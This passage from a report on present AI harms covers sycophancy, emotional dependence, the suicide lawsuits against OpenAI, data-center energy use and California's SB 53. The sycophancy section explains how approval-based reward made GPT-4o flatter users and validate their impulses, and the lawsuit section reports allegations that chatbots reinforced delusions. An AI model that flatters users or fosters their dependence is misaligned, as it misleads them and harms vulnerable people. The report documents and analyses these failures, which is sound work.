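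In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) makes the same distinction on a much larger scale. Two programmers can submit identical AI-assisted work even though one has learned from the AI and the other has only copied it. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce any ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and checked who went on to two international competitions that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that supervised contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute. But Yao only observed these programmers and didn't assign anyone to use AI, and people who enter programming contests for fun may not resemble ordinary students.

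Nobody has measured skill loss across a whole population, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but only for a few participants at a time. AI companies' records cover millions of users, but they show the work people do with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper argues only that existing data would not reveal whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, not that this is already happening. Tests before release can't reveal it either, because finding out whether junior programmers who use a model become good senior ones would take years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times.

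### How training on approval produces flattery

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's pursuit of human approval, often through overly flattering or agreeable answers. Sycophancy makes automation bias worse, because a person with a mistaken belief gets what looks like independent confirmation. It can also encourage emotional dependence, since a companion that always agrees is easier to be with than most friends.

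A model can learn to flatter people without anyone designing it to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT's models after they have learned from a large body of text. The model writes several responses to a request, and the training software scores them using reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely, so how the model behaves depends on how much weight each signal carries.

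Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The scores below are invented, and run from 0 to 1:

| Response | Quality | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws politely | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Praises the plan | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Training favors the honest answer until approval counts for more than about 46%, after which it favors praise. Because training adjusts the model this way over a huge number of requests, even a small advantage for flattery can change how the model talks to everyone.

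### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

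The updated GPT‑4o flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Neither check could catch the sycophancy, because none of the automated tests measured it and a trial that asks whether people like a model tends to favor one that flatters them. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

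By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

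On May 2, OpenAI published the longer account and promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to the judgment of its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and users seemed happy.

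Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to decide on releases. With this promise, OpenAI moved closer to treating ordinary failures the way a framework treats catastrophic ones, but it still set no public threshold for them.

### How many people become dependent

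A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published research on emotional dependence. In their trial, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to personal or impersonal topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The researchers did not control how long people used it, so the link may exist because lonely people used it more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without it. In a separate study, researchers used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content, which was rare and concentrated among a small group of heavy users.

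OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how common the most worrying conversations are. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published them that October, which turns its percentages into these numbers of people:

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | People each week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
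| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together because some people appear in more than one. The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are unwell or lonely. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may be getting help they would not have sought elsewhere.

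The estimates are also uncertain because the behavior is so rare. Imagine a million users, of whom 1,000 are truly over-attached. If OpenAI's software detects 800 of them, and wrongly flags just 0.07% of everyone else, it will flag about 1,500 people in all:

800 + (999,000 × 0.0007) ≈ 1,500

That matches the reported 0.15%, but nearly half of those people are flagged by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

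How much the October 2025 update helped depends on who does the measuring. These are OpenAI's three results for emotional reliance:

| Method | Older model | Reduction in bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, August version | About 80% |
| Automated test on difficult conversations | GPT-5, August version | 95% |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% |

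The 95% figure comes from test scores OpenAI published with the update, in which the share of acceptable responses rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. The clinicians compared the new model with a different baseline model, so their figure isn't directly comparable. Still, the automated test checks whether a model follows OpenAI's own policy, which OpenAI had just trained it to follow. Clinicians can object to an answer that follows the policy. They also disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the answers, so no single score can show how good the model is.

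All three methods judge what the model writes. None follows users to find out whether they became less dependent.

### The lawsuits over suicides

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), they claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. Raine died about two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. The family's complaint is about GPT-4o's original design.

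OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about several years of earlier suicidal thoughts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still make things worse in other messages. It will be difficult to prove that the chatbot changed the outcome for someone already at high risk.

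More families have since sued OpenAI. In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases in San Francisco and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose families brought wrongful-death claims.

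By December 1, 2026, the group of lawsuits had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to show that it had a dangerous defect but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service. The families reply that some design choices, such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety, count as product defects.

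An earlier case gives the families some support. In 2025, a federal court treated the app of Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, as a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that this applied only to claims about defects in the app, not to claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction may be hard to make for a chatbot, because its design consists largely of what it tends to write. Stan (2026) notes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI has since settled.

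OpenAI also faces cases outside the California group. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Florida sued the company in June, and eight more states did so on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising parents and other users that its products were safer than they were. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make people dependent. Unlike the families, who want compensation for particular deaths, the states are challenging how OpenAI describes and designs ChatGPT for everyone.

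### New safeguards and companion-chatbot laws

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which listed weaknesses it was working on. One was the reliability of its safeguards in long conversations. This matters because the people most at risk may talk to a chatbot for hours, while many safety tests use only a few messages. Alongside the October update, OpenAI widened access to crisis hotlines and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It also built a test from difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models responded reliably in more than 95% of them.

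OpenAI has since introduced "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT detect danger that becomes clear only over time. For example, someone might mention giving away a favourite guitar one day and ask an odd question about medicine the next, and neither message would be alarming alone. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence.

Some states regulate companion chatbots. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must tell users they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it was human. They must also suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required similar crisis procedures and reminders since November 2025. These laws set minimum duties, and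 a company could meet all of them with a model that is still very good at making users emotionally dependent on it.

### Learning from harm or reacting to it

A chatbot company has a commercial reason to keep people talking. Users who feel attached to a chatbot are more likely to come back and pay for it, and less likely to switch to a rival. OpenAI says it cares more about being useful than about how long people spend on ChatGPT, and it trains its models to encourage relationships with other people. It also has some evidence that safety need not drive customers away. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without safety summaries.

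The GPT-4o update is less reassuring because the users who tried the flattering version liked it. Treating approval as a sign of quality, as most businesses do, was enough for OpenAI to make that mistake, so good intentions would not have prevented it.

One reading of these events is that ordinary product safety works by learning from failures. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days, reversed it and explained in detail what had gone wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin, compared the longer one to a good engineering report after a system failure. Within six months, OpenAI was testing for sycophancy and emotional reliance. Airlines have become very safe in a similar way, by investigating each accident and changing their procedures.

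The other reading is that OpenAI already had warnings but acted only after people had been hurt. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. It was also researching emotional reliance and had published a study of it, but had not made that research part of its release process. Tests for emotional reliance became standard only in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. The allegations continued after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards that month. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after his son expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is true, the safeguards failed about six months after OpenAI strengthened them.

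The first reading fits sycophancy well, because the flattery was obvious, users complained at once, and OpenAI could undo it in a day. Emotional dependence, by contrast, grows slowly and in private, and the person affected may not regard it as a problem. OpenAI could not count on complaints to reveal it, so the existing research mattered more. The company's framework requires it to test for the known danger of biological weapons before release, even if nobody has yet been harmed. A similar rule for emotional reliance would have required OpenAI to turn its own research into a release test by the spring of 2025.

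## Environmental cost

A short text request to a chatbot uses very little electricity, but data centers as a whole use a great deal. They consumed 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects this to roughly double by 2030. Outsiders can't tell how much of the total comes from any particular AI model because developers publish few figures for individual models. The public therefore deals with this harm mainly through company-wide reports and local decisions about data centers.

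### Where the energy, water and emissions arise

Making the chips and servers for an AI model uses electricity, water and metals before training begins. Training then runs many chips for weeks or months. Answering one request takes far less energy than training, but requests continue for as long as people use the model.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so data centers also need cooling. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* explains that storage, networking equipment and backup power systems add to total electricity use, in proportions that vary greatly between data centers. Cooling by evaporating water often takes less electricity than cooling with air, but it uses up more local water.

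Emissions also depend on how the electricity is generated. The same model causes more emissions in a data center that runs on coal than in one that runs on wind. Many coal, gas and nuclear power stations also need their own cooling water.

### Counting the energy in one request

The most detailed public accounting for a large commercial chatbot comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power that Google's machines drew while running its Gemini chatbot and divided the energy by the number of prompts. They included the smaller models that help to route and rank requests. These are their results for a median text prompt in May 2025:

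| Part of the system | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines, kept ready for busy periods or failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-center overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

Engineers usually express overhead as a multiplier called power usage effectiveness. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and other overhead add 9% to what the computers use:

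(0.14 + 0.06 + 0.02) × 1.09 ≈ 0.24 watt-hours

An older data center with a multiplier of 1.6 would need about 0.35 watt-hours for the same work.

The energy estimate also depends heavily on what researchers choose to count. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers, they got 0.10 watt-hours. Their full figure for the same product in the same month is 2.4 times as high. Two measurements by outside researchers of one Llama model with 70 billion weights also differ, by a factor of about six.

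In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what the figure included. It isn't comparable with Google's figure, so the fact that it is 40% higher doesn't show that ChatGPT uses more energy per prompt.

### Why Google's and Mistral's figures differ

A month before Google's paper, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study, which also covers effects such as those of making the hardware. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives much higher figures for a 400-token reply, which is roughly 300 words:

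| | Google's median text prompt | Mistral's 400-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases (as carbon dioxide) | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Emissions from electricity | Reduced by Google's clean-power purchases | Based on the local grid |
| Making the hardware | Emissions only | Emissions, water and materials |
| Training | Not included | Reported separately |
| User's phone or computer | Not included | Not included |

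Mistral's reply appears to cause 38 times the emissions and use 173 times the water. Part of the difference comes from how the companies count electricity. Google uses market-based accounting, in which a company that buys clean power can subtract it from its emissions. Mistral uses location-based accounting, which reflects the power stations in the area. Google's paper gives both rates for 2024, 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after purchases and 345 before them. Adding 0.01 grams, mostly for making the hardware, gives:

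Market-based: 0.24 Wh × 94 g/kWh + 0.01 g ≈ 0.03 g

Location-based: 0.24 Wh × 345 g/kWh + 0.01 g ≈ 0.09 g

Google's purchases can help pay for new wind and solar farms, and the company can reasonably report them. But a solar farm in one region doesn't power a data center in another at midnight, and the location-based figure is closer to what the local grid emits.

Mistral's figure is still about 12 times Google's after this adjustment. Model size probably explains some of the gap. Mistral found that impacts are roughly proportional to model size for the same amount of text, and Google's median prompt may go to a fairly small model. Mistral's study also covers more of the supply chain, but its announcement doesn't give watt-hours per reply, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributes.

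The water figures are even harder to compare. Google counts only the water its data centers consume, mostly by evaporation, and leaves out the water used by power stations and chip factories. The 173-fold gap is therefore poor evidence that Mistral is more wasteful.

Mistral also reports 20,400 tonnes of greenhouse gases and 281,000 cubic meters of water for its Large 2 model. It labels these as the footprint of training, but adds that they apply "after 18 months of usage", which leaves it unclear how much of the total came from answering users. If all of it came from training, the model would have to write about 18 billion replies before they caused as much pollution as the training did:

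20,400,000,000 g ÷ 1.14 g ≈ 18 billion

When a developer releases new versions often, the environmental impact per reply can be high even if each version answers efficiently, because each training run supports fewer replies.

Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) describes Mistral's study, which the consultancy carried out, as the first release of audited results by a major generative AI company. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, partly because nobody has published reliable data on the impact of making the chips. It promised updates, but neither Mistral nor Google appears to have published a comparable account of a 2026 model. The IEA still asks technology companies for more systematic disclosure.

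### From one prompt to a whole service

Suppose that a chatbot receives 2.5 billion prompts a day and each uses 0.24 watt-hours:

2,500,000,000 × 0.24 Wh = 600 megawatt-hours a day

600 × 365 = 219,000 megawatt-hours, or 219 gigawatt-hours a year

That is about 0.05% of what the world's data centers used in 2025. The IEA similarly estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of the data center total.

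This calculation requires an average, but Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours is a median. Google ranks its models by energy per prompt, finds the one that handles the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. It chose this method because a few very demanding prompts can make the mean unrepresentative of ordinary use. The method makes sense for estimating the energy a typical prompt uses, but the demanding prompts matter most when calculating a total.

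The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. A video contains many images, and an agent asked to fix a program may read dozens of files, write pages of reasoning that the user never sees, run the program, and start again if the program fails. An agent can keep working while nobody is waiting for an answer. For one open-weight model, the agency estimates that the chips use about 0.05 watt-hours for a short text answer and about 50 watt-hours for an agent task with four to six rounds of reasoning.

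Now suppose that one request in every hundred uses 1,000 times as much energy as the rest. The median stays at 0.24 watt-hours, but the average rises elevenfold:

0.99 × 0.24 + 0.01 × 240 ≈ 2.6 watt-hours

The service would then use about 2,400 gigawatt-hours a year instead of 219. Its operator could truthfully publish the same median in both cases.

A median can also exaggerate progress. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. This is a large saving for everyday questions, but a company can lower its median by moving most of those questions to a smaller model, even if its hardest tasks use as much energy as before.

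### How much electricity data centers use

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, slightly more than the 950 it projected earlier in the year. The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), so it depends on assumptions about government policy.

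Carbon dioxide emissions from data centers would rise by 70% by 2030, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Electricity use would double in roughly the same period, so each kilowatt-hour would become about 15% cleaner on average:

1.7 ÷ 2 = 0.85

The averages don't show how much regions differ. By 2030, natural gas would supply around 60% of the electricity for data centers in the United States, and coal would supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centers in China. In the EU, about 70% would come from renewable sources.

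The IEA expects these emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. That share is too small to make AI a leading cause of climate change, but 350 million tonnes is a lot for an industry to add while countries are trying to cut their emissions.

AI's share of this growth is uncertain, because data centers also run video streaming, online shops and company databases. The IEA separates out "AI-focused" data centers, which have large numbers of specialised chips. Their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers. The agency expects it to triple by 2030, to about 465 terawatt-hours, which implies roughly 155 in 2025, or a third of the total for all data centers. This figure only approximates AI's share, because ordinary data centers also run some AI.

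Simple text chats can't account for most of those 155 terawatt-hours if using them to replace every internet search would take fewer than 4. Training, video, agents and business uses must make up much of the rest, but the companies that publish per-prompt figures haven't said how much electricity each of these uses takes. Planners therefore have to guess whether demand would keep growing if, for example, people lost interest in AI video.

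Construction is also uncertain, because companies announce more data centers than they build, and shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are slowing some projects. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks make very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but it sees a greater chance of higher demand afterwards.

### Bills, air and water near data centers

Data centers affect nearby residents much more directly than a global average suggests. The IEA estimates that they use about 1.5% of electricity worldwide, but 20% to 30% in some of the regions where they cluster.

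Whether they raise other people's bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for new equipment. Imagine a grid that costs $100 million a year to run and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents for each. A data center adds 250 million kilowatt-hours of demand. If the existing grid can cope, the cost falls to 8 cents, because more customers share it:

$100 million ÷ 1.25 billion kWh = 8 cents

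If the grid needs upgrades costing another $50 million a year, and everyone shares them equally, the cost rises to 12 cents:

$150 million ÷ 1.25 billion kWh = 12 cents

Regulators could instead charge the data center for the upgrades. But a company may request a larger connection than it ends up using, and other customers could then have to pay for the unneeded equipment.

Some developers are avoiding slow grid connections by building gas-fired power plants on site. The IEA estimates that such plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. They can move air pollution from a distant power station into a neighborhood. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, have fought the pollution from a data center belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. Organizers describe the issue as part of a longer history of placing polluting industries in Black communities (Mahoney,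 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters rejected data center development and that citizens started more than half of the measures.

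The results show strong opposition in those places, but they don't measure national opinion, because towns where residents have already gathered signatures against a data center are likely to vote against it. Climate change may also not have been the main reason for the opposition. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI expansion.

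The dispute has also reached state politics. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the exemption's cost is approaching $3.3 billion.

A local vote to block a data center can protect a town's water or air, but it may do nothing for the climate. If the company builds it in the next state instead, its emissions will stay the same, or rise if the grid there uses more coal.

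### What companies disclose about a model

Google's electricity use rose from 2023 to 2024 while its market-based emissions from electricity fell, according to its sustainability report. Company-wide totals like these don't separate one model from another, or Gemini from YouTube. Attributing electricity use to a model is even harder when the developer rents computing power, because the electricity may appear in the cloud company's report, combined with that of thousands of other customers.

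The EU AI Act comes closer to a figure for each model. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes a model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the computing resources used if they don't know it. But they have to give this documentation only to regulators, and only on request, and the requirement doesn't cover water or chip manufacturing. Most developers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt unless the model is among the most capable.

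EU rules require larger data centers to report their energy and water use. These reports help governments plan, but they don't break down use by model. Local planning boards can likewise ask how much power and water a building needs, but they usually have no say over which models the company will run there.

What outsiders can find out depends largely on whether they can download the model:

| Information | Model with public weights | Model available only as a service |
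|---|---|---|
| Energy for a standard request on a particular chip | Anyone with the chip can measure it | The developer has to publish it |
| Energy in ordinary use | Each company that runs it has to publish its own figure | The developer has to publish it |
| Energy and water used in training | The developer has to publish them | The developer has to publish them |

Independent tests can also mislead readers about how much energy a model uses in practice. The AI Energy Score, a public comparison of models, runs one request at a time so that every model faces the same conditions. Commercial services process many requests together, which usually takes less energy per request. The score can help a buyer choose between two downloadable models, but it doesn't measure how much energy either would use in a busy data center.

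The GPT-6 Astra system card has no section on environmental effects, so customers can't use it to choose the OpenAI model that uses the least energy.

### Infrastructure policy or model design

The strongest case for leaving this harm to energy and planning policy is that power stations, grids and cooling systems serve many models. Replacing a coal plant with wind farms cuts the emissions of every model the plant powered. Delaying one model might not reduce the harm at all, because the company could use the same chips for another. Governments also have powers that developers lack, including control over grid charges and permits. The IEA recommends using these powers to coordinate data centers with new power supplies, share the costs fairly and encourage data centers to reduce demand when the grid is under strain.

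Capability tests would also be the wrong tool for this harm, but it doesn't follow that developers have no responsibility for it. A service's emissions from electricity are the product of three numbers:

Emissions = number of requests × energy per request × emissions per unit of electricity

Energy policy mostly affects the emissions from each kilowatt-hour. Developers influence how much energy each prompt uses when they decide how big a model is, how long it reasons and which model answers by default. They also influence the number of prompts when they decide whether to add AI to every search or document. Google's own figures show how much these choices matter. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold cut in energy for the median prompt to improvements in Google's models, but only a 1.4-fold cut in emissions per kilowatt-hour to cleaner electricity and changes in where the work ran.

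More efficient models don't guarantee lower emissions. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. People gave AI more tasks and harder ones, which outweighed the savings. Lower prices probably encouraged some of that growth. Local and national governments need to prepare for the possibility that total electricity use may rise even as each task uses less.

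Treating environmental harm purely as infrastructure policy also leaves governments short of information. A state deciding whether to approve a new gas plant would benefit from knowing whether the demand for electricity comes from medical research, office software or AI-generated videos. Only the AI companies can provide this information, and they could do so without agreeing to delay a model.

### Claimed environmental benefits

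AI could also save energy, for example by finding faults in power lines, reducing waste in factories and using existing grids more fully. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times the electricity that data centers may use in 2030.

The comparison is less favorable than it looks because the agency's figure for data centers is a projection of what they are likely to use, while the savings will happen only if companies overcome barriers to adopting AI. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that the biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. Open-data policies also cover only 10% of global electricity consumption, which makes it harder to build tools that save power.

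Energy savings can also lead to more consumption, since a factory that spends less on energy may lower its prices and produce more. The IEA separately estimates that economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. Its measures of savings and growth aren't identical, but the upper end of that range could cancel out the 3% saving.

One useful AI application does not justify the energy use of all the others. Software that adjusts a cement kiln may need far less computing power than a video generator, and a company could run the first without building the second. Anyone claiming a benefit should identify the system, subtract the energy it uses and compare the result with what would have happened without it. Even a saving that passes this test does not help a town where a data center is depleting the water supply.

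## How laws on frontier models draw the line

California and New York have written much of the companies' division between catastrophic and present harms into law. Both states require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but only for catastrophic risks, and their definitions of those risks leave out nearly all of the five present harms. The EU's AI Act is broader because it counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. But the code of practice that helps developers comply names only four risks they must always assess, all close to what the companies' frameworks already cover. Some international pledges from late 2026 go further, though companies face no known penalty for breaking them.

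### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, mainly affects companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, or plan to (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but they choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards.

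A risk is catastrophic under this law if it is foreseeable and meets three main conditions:

1. The model would contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
2. The harm would come from "a single incident".
3. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

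The third condition excludes most of the present harms, whatever their size. Suppose a model invents a drug dose while writing a hospital's treatment guide, and 60 patients are seriously injured the same night. That is more than 50 people in what is arguably one incident, but an unintentional error about a dose isn't assault or anything else on the list. Rejecting job applicants because of their race isn't on the list either, though it may be illegal. Neither is making a lonely person dependent on a chatbot or using a lot of electricity.

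Privacy is a partial exception. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network without supervision and stole millions of records, that would be a cyberattack, which would meet the definition if the damage to property exceeded $1 billion. A model that revealed the same records in ordinary conversations would not meet the definition.

The duty to report accidents is broader in one respect, because it applies even if only one person is hurt, provided the developer has lost control of the model. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law would not require a report about the 60 patients in the example, because nobody had lost control of the model.

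The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A misleading claim about how often a model hallucinates would fall under ordinary consumer law instead. Developers must publish a list of the languages a new model supports, but they don't have to say how well it works in each one.

### What "a single incident" does to harms that add up

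The second condition matters most for harms that are small for each person. The invented chatbot in the earlier example contributed to 120 grave injuries a week, more than twice California's threshold. But each injury happened to a different user in a different conversation, so a court would probably count them as 120 incidents with one victim each.

An earlier draft might have treated such cases differently. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Lawmakers later halved the required number of victims, but they also removed "scheme, or course of conduct", wording that would have made it easier to count victims across several incidents.

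The difference is clearest for fraud. Imagine that an AI agent, acting without supervision, tricks six million people out of $200 each over a year:

6,000,000 × $200 = $1.2 billion

This is theft by false pretense, which the law lists, and the total is more than $1 billion. It would clearly have been one scheme under the earlier wording, but the final wording lets the developer argue that it was six million separate thefts. Meta's framework, by contrast, adds up the losses from large-scale scams.

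The earlier wording would still have excluded most of the present harms, because it also required the model to have a "dangerous capability". Discrimination is also hard to cover because the financial threshold counts only property. If a hiring model's rejections cost a million people $2,000 each in wages, their losses would total $2 billion, but wages from a job they never had probably aren't property.

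### Why California chose a narrow law

California's lawmakers knew about the harms they were leaving out of SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on the bill, lists bias, unreliable answers, privacy violations and environmental damage among the risks that "have already had real-world impacts". It describes loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users as less established.

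Lawmakers focused on the less established risks mainly because experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom advised them to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. A search engine can help someone find out which pathogens are deadliest, but the experts argued that a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one. This test is very close to OpenAI's criterion that a harm be net new, and both exclude discrimination because older software discriminates too.

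The committee's analysis discusses emotional dependence, describing people who form "intimate social bonds" with chatbots that flatter them to keep them engaged. But it treats these bonds mainly as a weakness that propagandists could exploit, and the final definition covers neither the propaganda nor the dependence.

Another argument for the law's scope is that the least understood risks most need new evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to help with a dilemma, since acting too early could lock in bad policies and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore makes companies disclose what they know and gives officials a way to check it. By this argument, discrimination and false court citations have less need of a disclosure law, because experiments and court records already provide evidence of them. But the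 argument doesn't work for every present harm. Nobody has measured how much skill people are losing to AI, and developers hold most of the data on emotional dependence and on the energy each model uses. A disclosure law could have required developers to share some of this information without letting anyone block a release.

Politics also mattered, because a longer list of harms would probably have brought more opposition. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and could have stopped some models from being released. One of his objections was that the bill was based on a model's size, regardless of whether anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Acting on that objection would lead towards rules for hiring software and medical records. SB 53 instead kept the focus on size and required less of developers. Even so, before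 it passed, opponents got lawmakers to drop a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and lower the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

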